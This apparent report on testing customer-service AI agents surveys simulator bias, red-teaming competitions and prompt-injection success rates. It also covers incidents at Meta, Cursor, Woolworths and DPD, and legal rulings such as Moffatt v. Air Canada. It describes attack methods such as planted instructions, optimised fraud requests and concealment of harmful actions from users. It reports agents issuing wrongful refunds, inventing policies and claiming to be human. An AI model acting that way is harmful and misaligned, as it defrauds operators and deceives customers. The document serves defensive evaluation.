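An agent's success rate depends on which model simulates the customer, even when the customer is ordinary. *Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the shop's agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Leaderboard readers might mistake a gap of that size between two agents for real progress.

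The study then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. The researchers had sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in the simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of the five.

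Chance may partly explain the first result. Tasks selected because an agent failed them five times in a row will include some where it was just unlucky, and it would probably do better on those in any new test. Chance can't easily explain the second result, because the agent averaged well above 60% with the simulated customer across all the shop tasks, so chance alone should not have lowered the figure for these tasks to 39%.

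The agent also succeeded more often for speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of tasks) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although there were only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers in that age group. An airline that tested its agent with a single simulated customer would miss this difference.

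A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out all 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people.

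Human participants also differ from real customers, because they were paid to play a role and had no flight or money of their own at stake. A participant who overlooks part of the instructions may leave the database in the wrong state, and the program will count that against the agent.

Errors by simulated customers spoil tasks more often in some benchmarks than in others. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise examine 194 conversations from the bank tests. Only 4, or about 2%, contained a critical error by the simulated customer, such as invented identity details that would prevent even a perfect agent from succeeding. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a successor to these benchmarks, and found critical errors in 244, or 28%.

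The main criticism still applies even when there are few critical errors, because a simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still be far more patient and better organised than a real one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out much of the variety in people's expertise and language.

### Faults in the tasks

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Agents had significantly higher success rates on the 26 tasks. They also appeared less overconfident, since a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is sure of a correct result. Old scores on the full airline set may therefore understate how well agents can apply the policy.

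Errors can also inflate scores. Models released after τ-bench may have encountered its tasks in their training data, so *Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o, an older model, as its agent. Shi and colleagues had each banking task checked by two reviewers who had not written the tasks, and they searched the completed runs for unintended shortcuts. An airline that writes its own test set needs the same kind of review, especially for requests where the policy allows more than one reasonable outcome.

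Even a benchmark task with no flaws measures only whether the agent did the job. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, people also rated qualities such as the conversation's efficiency and whether they would use the agent again. These ratings had little relation to τ-bench's pass-or-fail results. A customer may be satisfied with a refund she should not have received, or annoyed by a correct refusal.

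## Tests with attackers

The simulated customers in τ-bench and its successors may be vague or demanding, but they don't plan ways to get around the policy, as some real customers do. Outsiders also try to get around it by hiding instructions in documents. To test whether an agent withstands these attacks, researchers offer people prizes for attacking it or build a program that attacks it. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. This rate depends heavily on what they count as an attempt.

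### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success. Participants did not know which of 22 models they were attacking. They could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material that it read. Automated judges scored the attacks, and human experts decided appeals.

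The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 policy violations, or about one for every 29 attempts. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour that the organisers targeted. Attacks through planted content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. When the goal was a forbidden action, rather than a forbidden statement or a leak, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

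The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one try per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, they succeeded on nearly all behaviours for most models. So an attacker with a collection of working attacks needs far fewer attempts than the people who discovered them.

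*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which covered only indirect injection. Each scenario started partway through a conversation in which a user had given the agent an innocent task. The participant controlled one piece of material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

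The 464 participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13. Some agents called tools, as an airline's agent does, in fields such as online shopping and finance. Attacks on these agents succeeded more often (4.82%) than attacks on agents that wrote software (2.51%) or operated a graphical interface (3.13%).

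Neither competition found that more capable models were reliably safer. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The developer mattered more, and the Claude and GPT models were the most robust. Attacks that beat a robust model were also the most likely to work on other models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, almost never worked on Opus.

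Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models, because fixed collections of attacks go out of date quickly.

### Why the two sets of rates are not comparable

The figures of 27.1% for planted content in 2025 and at most 8.5% in 2026 don't show that agents became much safer in a year, though the newer models may well be safer.

Reported success rates differ partly because they use different denominators. The 2025 paper divides successes by user sessions and reports an average of 12.7% over all attacks. But Gray Swan reports rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models in the same competition. An average can't be higher than its highest component, so the two sets of figures must measure different things. Andy Zou gives another figure in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%.

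In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed promising. They submitted about 67,600 of their 272,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by all attempts, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions instead would have given 12.8%.

The competitions also defined success differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also passed the concealment check in only about half of those. Without the concealment rule, the attackers' success rate against it would have been about twice as high. An airline that pays a wrongful refund loses the money whether or not the agent mentions it, so the higher figure is probably more relevant.

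The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. *INFUSE* reports a rate of 19.6% with a language model as the judge and 15.4% for the same attacks with a set of fixed checks.

Finally, the attackers worked under different conditions. Those in 2026 could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. But they had only one turn, while participants in 2025 could hold a longer conversation with the agent. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, tested the same commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. An airline that relied on a single-message test could therefore choose the wrong model, because its customers can send several messages.

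### Customers who want a forbidden refund

Most of the competition scenarios have little to do with customer service. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces a closer match, τ-break, a version of τ-bench in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. It keeps 20 of the 50 airline tasks, all with requests that would break a rule, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, changing a basic economy booking or adding insurance after the purchase. For the online shop, it adds a rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before any sensitive action, and 30 test cases in which the agent breaks the policy if it acts without this check.

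An attack counts as successful only if the agent takes the specific action the attacker wanted. If the agent tries to cancel a non-refundable ticket and calls the wrong tool, it has performed badly, but the airline has lost nothing.

A language model played the customer in two ways. It either just pursued the request, as in ordinary τ-bench, or studied the policy first and planned how to get round it. Nakash and colleagues ran each task four times and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded, the estimate is

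$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass^k, the measure of reliability in the ordinary tests, requires success in every trial. An attacker needs only one. With GPT-4o as both customer and agent, the success rates were:

| Customer | Airline, one attempt | Airline, four attempts | Shop, one attempt | Shop, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just asks | 42.5% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
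| Plans around the policy | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

Many of the airline's losses would therefore have taken no skill to cause. A well-known all-purpose jailbreak did worse than simply asking, at 35.0%, so a test that uses only such jailbreaks could make an agent look much safer than it is.

The shop's rule was much harder to break, perhaps because "verify first" is one fixed step, while a refund decision depends on several facts about the ticket. But other models followed it less reliably than GPT-4o. With Qwen2.5 70B as the agent, the planning customer succeeded on 46.7% of the shop tasks at least once in four attempts.

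Reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each reply reduced the attack success rate on the first attempt. Within four attempts, though, the planning customer succeeded on more than 80% of the airline tasks, averaged over five models.

These models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better. The planning customer had the complete policy, whereas a real customer might know only the published fare conditions. The airline test has only 20 tasks, and some of them may be among the 24 in the original set that a later audit found faulty.

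### Newer models in a simulated service department

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in 14 fields, including customer service. The customer service agent can issue refunds and store credit, change orders and write to customers without approval. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most companies still require approval for high-impact actions, but wanted to measure the worst plausible case.

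They first gave the agents malicious requests in plain words. In customer service, the only ones that ever worked were for financial fraud, such as a refund after the return period had ended. GPT-5.4 carried out 25% of the fraud requests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 10%, and the Claude models none. All the agents resisted plain requests to disclose other customers' data, send abusive emails, cancel orders in bulk, misuse another customer's account or state false company policies. (In a related field, the management of customer records, some plain requests of other kinds did succeed.)

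Fraud may be harder to recognise because issuing refunds is the agent's normal work. A request for every customer's address is suspicious in itself, but the agent has to check the order date to recognise an improper refund request.

Chen and colleagues then had an automated attacker rework the requests through up to ten rounds of trial and error against an agent running on GPT-5.1. They tested the successful attacks on the other agents. The table gives the success rates in customer service. In the last column, the user is innocent and the attack arrives through content or tools.

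| Model and agent software | Fraud, plain request | Fraud, optimised attack | All direct attacks, optimised | All indirect attacks, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 25.0% | 95.0% | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 10.0% | 95.0% | 70.2% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 10.0% | 75.0% | 40.3% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 0.0% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 23.4% |
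| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.0% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

All the direct fraud figures are multiples of 5, so 95.0% probably means 19 attacks out of 20. With so few cases, the difference between 95% and 75% is not very reliable, but that between 95% and zero certainly is.

The GPT models did worse on false policy statements than on financial fraud. In every test in this category, optimised direct attacks got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 to confirm a company rule that did not exist, such as a 90-day refund period. A customer could then try to hold the company to that answer, as Jake Moffatt did with an answer from Air Canada's chatbot. But Moffatt had asked an honest question, and a tribunal might have less sympathy for someone who had manipulated the agent.

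The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Direct attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 1.3% of the time in Claude Code and 17.9% in OpenClaw, two programs that run the model as an agent. An airline therefore can't assume its own agent will match a model's published score.

The comparison between developers is not entirely fair, because the attacks had all beaten GPT-5.1 and so probably suited its close relatives best. These attacks rarely carried over to Claude, but an attacker who had spent the ten rounds on Claude might have done better. A model can also have a low figure because it is incompetent. GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model, had a direct success rate of only 31.2%, but Chen and colleagues found that it seldom refused and often failed to complete the harmful task.

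The indirect attacks include tampered descriptions of the agent's tools, which an airline's customers can't normally edit. This matters most for Gemini 3 Pro. Across all 14 fields, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded against it 63.4% of the time, while attacks through its surroundings, such as emails and web pages, succeeded 26.7% of the time. The lower figure is closer to the risk from a doctored letter.

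### What repetition does to a small success rate

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.005$ and $k = 100$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. The attacker would have a better than even chance after 139 attempts. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the attacker would need eight attempts.

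Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the attacker's chances when some targets are much weaker than others. In τ-break, the success rate on one attempt was 70.0%. The formula gives about a 99% chance of at least one success in four attempts, but the actual figure was 85.0%. All four attempts failed in 3 of the 20 airline tasks, while the attack nearly always worked in most of the others.

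The same thing happened with Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, Opus should have withstood every attempt in only about 7 of the 37 scenarios. It did so in 24, so the successes were concentrated in the other 13.

Whether this helps the airline depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose 95 of the airline's 100 rules always hold, and an attempt to break any of the other five works 10% of the time. The average success rate across all the rules is 0.5%. A customer who wants one particular thing has only about a 5% chance of getting it, even after 100 attempts, because the rule in her way is probably one that always holds. A fraudster who is happy with any gain and tries each rule once has a 41% chance of breaking at least one.

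The formula underestimates the danger once somebody has found an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. So an attacker whose first attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of working may have an even chance once one has succeeded. He can also reuse the same text in other scenarios and against other models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

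Attackers also differ in skill. A small number of participants produced a large share of the successes, so the average success rate is too low for an expert and too high for a beginner. A live operator can also take measures that the competition organisers didn't, such as closing the account of a customer who has made thirty suspicious requests.

### How much harder attacks have become

AISI's testers have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have tested, but the time they need has risen from minutes to hours. The 1,700 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's newer classifiers aren't comparable with these times, because they are the combined total for all the testers. That test also concerned weapons of mass destruction, which developers guard against with special training and filters that usually don't cover something like an airline's refund rule.

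The main published evidence on prompt injection comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. The results are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates for attacks from the 2025 competition after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to other services, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.

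The figures for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, are more useful because they cover several developers' models on one benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these success rates within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
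| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt, more often than they succeeded against Opus 5 with 15. With 15 attempts on Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time. That rate would have been about 38% if the attempts had been independent, so here too some targets were much weaker than others.

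Some developers have made much more progress than others. Sol's rate is almost the same as its predecessor's, GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, so upgrading may give an operator little extra protection. The figures come from Anthropic's own system card, and a developer may defend its model better against a benchmark it knows well. Still, the gap between 2.0% and 16.5% is large enough that Opus 5 probably has a real advantage.

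### From a success rate to a number of losses

NIST, the US standards agency whose AI centre helped with the 2026 competition, describes such contests as a way to assess how secure systems are under attack. The contests show that a failure is possible and give some idea of how much work it takes a skilled person to cause it. An airline that wants to estimate its losses also has to know how many of its customers will try to cause one.

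Suppose an airline's agent has a million conversations a year, and 2% of attacks on it succeed in getting a wrongful refund. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, the airline can expect one wrongful refund every five years. If one in 1,000 is an attack, it can expect 20 a year. If a working attack then spreads on social media and succeeds half the time, the same 1,000 attacks will produce 500 wrongful refunds. The agent is equally resistant to attack in the first two cases, and a competition would give it the same score in both.

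A test in which every attack fails leaves a similar uncertainty. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. If those attempts had been independent and typical of future ones, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%, since at that rate 6,000 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. But the calculation doesn't cover an attacker better than any of the participants. Willison accepts that model training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage. By that standard, an airline might let its agent issue small refunds, which it can often recover, but not give it access to every passenger's itinerary.

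## Incident reports and legal rulings

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant. They didn't need expert skill because the system lacked a basic identity check. Incidents like this show how deployed agents fail with real customers and how their operators respond. Most of what the public knows about them comes from company statements and press reports, so the cause is much clearer in some cases than in others.

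### Instagram accounts and a missing identity check

Account theft was a problem for Instagram's owner, Meta, long before it introduced its AI support assistant. In March 2024, US state attorneys general complained to Meta about account theft in a letter from their national association, *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (NAAG, 2024). They quoted the owner of a blocked business account who had tried every way of reaching Meta and never got a reply. Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 and promised it would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.

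On 31 May 2026, Meta discovered that outsiders were misusing the recovery system. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a breach notice to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the assistant could have a password-reset link emailed, but a bug kept the system from properly checking whether the address belonged to the account. Strangers could therefore receive links for other people's accounts. According to Meta, they could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The intruders may have had access to private messages, birth dates and contact details, but Meta says it doesn't know what they viewed.

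The number of victims is uncertain. Meta reported 20,225 in a filing in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reports "at least" 20,225 people, while The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers the figure an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the real owners. An upper bound is more plausible, since Meta gives the same explanation for its Nebraska figure of 37.

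It is also unclear whether the total covers the whole world or only the United States. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) describes all the victims as Americans. But Maine and Nebraska, with about 1% of the US population, had only 67 victims between them, a rate that would give about 7,000 nationwide. Either the total includes other countries, or the attackers targeted other states more heavily.

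Accounts of the attack conflict on two other points. The Maine filing dates the first takeovers to around 17 April, but Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Engadget also reports security researchers' claims that two-factor authentication did not protect accounts, which contradicts Meta's notice. Meta has login records that the researchers lack, but it also has an interest in reporting a shorter and smaller incident.

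On the day of the discovery, Meta switched off the assistant and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity and choose new passwords. It promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### A jailbreak or a fault of authorisation?

Commentators disagree about what kind of attack this was. Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security company Sophos, called it a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, which cites the Guardian. An earlier article in The Decoder described it as both a prompt injection and a case of a confused deputy, a program induced to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. The blogger astral100 argues in *The Deputy Did What It Was Told* that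 the fault lay in the authority Meta gave the assistant, and quotes Simon Willison's view that the attack "hardly even qualifies as a prompt injection".

An authorisation failure seems a better explanation than a jailbreak. A jailbreak gets a model to break a rule, but helping people reset passwords was the assistant's job, and there is no public evidence that it had been instructed to refuse unfamiliar addresses. An ordinary web form with the same bug would also have sent the links, while repairing the check would have stopped them even with the model in place, however persuasive the attackers were.

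The other view has some merit, since the attackers did get what they wanted by talking to the assistant. A more cautious agent might have questioned a request to use a new address, but this would have been an unreliable second line of defence.

Meta says in its notice that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. This may be accurate, but it is little comfort to the victims, since Meta was responsible for both parts. The distinction does matter for the repair, because an operator that reads about hackers tricking a chatbot might pay for a more resistant model when it needs to fix the code that decides whose account the agent may change.

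### Cursor's invented rule

Cursor is a program that helps developers write code. In April 2025, some users found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. According to eWeek, one of them wrote to customer support and was told in an email signed "Sam" that Cursor allowed one device per subscription "as a core security feature".

Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was an AI agent. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, apologised on Reddit and confirmed that customers could use several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* attributes the logouts to a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, it created unwanted sessions.

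The agent had therefore presented a bug as a policy. Models often fill gaps in their information with something plausible, and a device limit was plausible because many subscription services have one. The false policy was worse than an ordinary wrong answer because a customer who believed it would have had no reason to report the bug. She might have bought a second subscription or put up with the logouts instead.

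Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the developer who reported it, and began labelling AI-written support emails. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users cancelled their subscriptions but doesn't say how many. She also quotes a customer who had stopped using Cursor because of a different, persistent error, after support sent the customer the same unhelpful reply several times. So even a count of cancellations would not show how many customers left because of the invented rule.

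The evidence for the cause is unusually good. Within days, Truell publicly admitted that his company's AI had made up a policy, although he had strong reasons not to.

### Old scripts and wrong prices at Woolworths

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths has used an assistant named Olive since 2018. In February 2026, customers complained about how it talked on the phone. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports that after one customer gave a date of birth, Olive said its mother was born in the same year. Others described fake typing sounds, and one said that Olive had claimed to be a real person and recalled its mother's angry voice.

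A person wrote at least part of Olive's life story, though it looks like a language model's invention. Woolworths said an employee had written replies about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that it had now removed them. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggests in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that a birth date probably triggered a matching line in an old set of fixed rules. If so, a better model would not have prevented the replies.

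The scripted lines about birthdays explain the remark about the mother's year of birth, but less obviously Olive's claim to be human. The AI Incident Database's *Woolworths Group* page lists the episode under a title that places it after an upgrade to Google's Gemini model, which suggests another cause. Woolworths had announced a partnership with Google in January. An outsider cannot tell which remarks were scripted without Olive's logs.

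Olive also got prices wrong. The newspaper The Age found that its prices for some canned tomatoes differed from those on the Woolworths website, according to Particle.news' *Woolworths Reins In 'Olive' After Odd Banter and Pricing Errors*. When Gal asked for a product's price, Olive told him whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees. He thinks a weak connection to the live price database could produce outdated prices. That is a reasonable inference, but Woolworths has not confirmed it.

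The remarks about a mother got most of the attention, but a wrong price matters much more to a family on a tight budget. It is also harder to notice, because the customer has to check the answer against another source.

### A poem about DPD

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a missing parcel, and the delivery company DPD's chatbot could neither help him nor connect him to a person. At his request, it told him a joke and wrote a poem about how bad it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that it also swore when he asked it to, after telling him that it wasn't allowed to.

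This was a jailbreak in the broad sense, since a user got the agent to break its operator's rules. It took almost no effort, and the only harm was embarrassment to DPD. DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. The company said when the error arose but not what it was. The update might have removed an instruction, changed the model or switched off a filter, and each would call for a different precaution.

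The more serious failure came before the poem, when the chatbot gave Beauchamp neither information about his lost parcel nor a way to reach a human worker. After ten entertaining minutes with the chatbot, he wrote that he was no closer to finding the parcel. If he had given up before asking for a joke, the failure would have been just as bad for him but would almost certainly not have made the news.

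### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada provides better evidence than these press reports, because a tribunal examined the documents and published its reasons. The airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement fare after travel, and its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the correct rule.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. There was no evidence that the employee had said anything about applying later. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada representative admitted that it had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

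Moffatt had no lawyer and did not use the term "negligent misrepresentation", but the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one. This required Moffatt to show that five things were more likely than not:

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care. | It did, because it was providing a service to a consumer. |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page on bereavement travel. |
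| It made the statement negligently. | It had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. |
| The reliance caused a loss. | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare. |

The fourth finding is probably the most important for other operators. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A link to the correct policy is therefore a weak defence if the chatbot's answer is wrong.

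The best-known part of the case is the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That phrase is the tribunal's, although Gal attributes the argument to Air Canada. The airline said, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have meant that it was not liable for what its human employees tell customers. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

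The tribunal calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, including taxes and charges. It awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal seems to have made two addition errors of ten dollars each, both in the airline's favour. Based on its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.

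Although the ruling is famous, the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal handles claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, as AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains, and it decided this case on written submissions alone.

Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but did not give them to the tribunal, so the tribunal never decided whether such terms could protect an operator. Another company might argue that a customer was unreasonable to rely on its agent, and point to a clear contract term or a prominent warning that the agent makes mistakes.

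The tribunal in the Air Canada case did not say how much care would have been enough. Every language model gives some false answers, so a future court may have to decide whether an operator was negligent if it tested its agent thoroughly and corrected known errors, but the agent still misled a customer. The Air Canada decision is little help with that question because the airline gave no evidence of any precautions.

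### How a failure breaks the law

When an agent fails, its operator can be in breach of a legal duty through negligence, but some laws can be broken without carelessness, a financial loss or a customer complaint.

#### Misleading statements

The Australian Consumer Law forbids businesses to mislead or deceive people in trade, and it separately forbids false statements about prices. The national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), can take a business to court over either without having to show that the business meant to mislead anyone or was careless. If Woolworths' chatbot, Olive, told a customer that a tin of tomatoes cost less than it did, Woolworths could not defend itself simply by showing that it had chosen a good model and tested it.

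Woolworths warns people who open the chat that Olive may make mistakes. Such a warning helps only if it changes the overall impression that customers get. A general warning probably does little to correct a specific price, because customers can't tell from it that the price is wrong.

The ACCC has already sued Woolworths over its pricing, but ACCC and Woolworths' *Statement of Agreed Facts* shows that the case concerns "Prices Dropped" tickets, not the company's assistant, Olive. University of Sydney's article argues that this context makes Olive's errors harder to dismiss as an isolated glitch. The context may well make the regulator pay closer attention, but allegations about how Woolworths set its discounts are not evidence of why Olive quoted the wrong price.

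Cursor's false answer was about the terms of a service, which consumer law generally also covers. The DPD chatbot's poem broke the company's own rules but probably no law. Ranking failures by embarrassment would wrongly treat the poem as the more serious of the two.

#### Missing notices

An agent can also break the law by leaving something out. Under EU law, an airline that cancels a flight must give each affected passenger a written notice of rights to compensation and assistance. Suppose an airline's agent handles a cancellation and rebooks everyone correctly and politely, but never sends the notice. Because the passengers are satisfied and the database is right, the agent might pass all the checks used in τ-bench, even though the airline has not met its legal duty.

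Requests with a legal deadline create a similar risk. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company normally has one month to respond when a customer asks it to delete her data. If she asks in a chat and the agent replies that it has passed the request on, but never calls the tool to do so, the month still starts, and nobody at the company knows about the request until she complains.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

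The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. An airline that builds an agent on another company's model and offers it under the airline's brand could therefore be the agent's provider, even though it did not train the model.

Support emails signed "Sam" gave customers no hint that a machine had written them, so the exception to the disclosure rule would be hard to claim. A customer who knew that an AI had written the email might have checked the invented policy sooner. The Cursor incident happened more than a year before the rule applied, and Anysphere started labelling its AI emails voluntarily.

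Article 50 does not require the agent's answers to be accurate. If an agent always discloses that it is an AI but misstates the refund policy, consumer law applies.

#### Data protection

If an agent reveals one customer's data to another, the operator may have broken a duty to protect that data, and it may break a second duty if it doesn't report the breach. The GDPR, for example, requires appropriate security. It also normally requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

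In the United States, state laws set most reporting rules. Meta wrote to Nebraska's attorney general five days after it discovered the Instagram problem, and ClaimDepot reports that it planned to notify users electronically on 19 June, two weeks later. This Week in Security reports that some users heard earlier because Instagram had already started sending them password-reset notices.

In its breach notice, Meta describes a missing check and lists the repairs, but doesn't concede that its security fell below the legal standard. A regulator or court would probably look at the whole system, including who decided that the assistant could send reset links and whether anyone tested how it handled an unfamiliar address. Whether the attack counts as prompt injection would matter much less, because the owner of a stolen account suffers the same harm either way.

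#### Supervision

In some industries, a company can break the law by failing to supervise its agent, even if the agent has harmed nobody. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires them to supervise their business, and its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns that AI agents may act without a human checking their work, exceed the authority the user intended to give them, and take so many steps that the firm can't trace how they reached a result. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to record what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. The report creates no new legal duties, but it tells firms what FINRA's examiners are likely to ask about.

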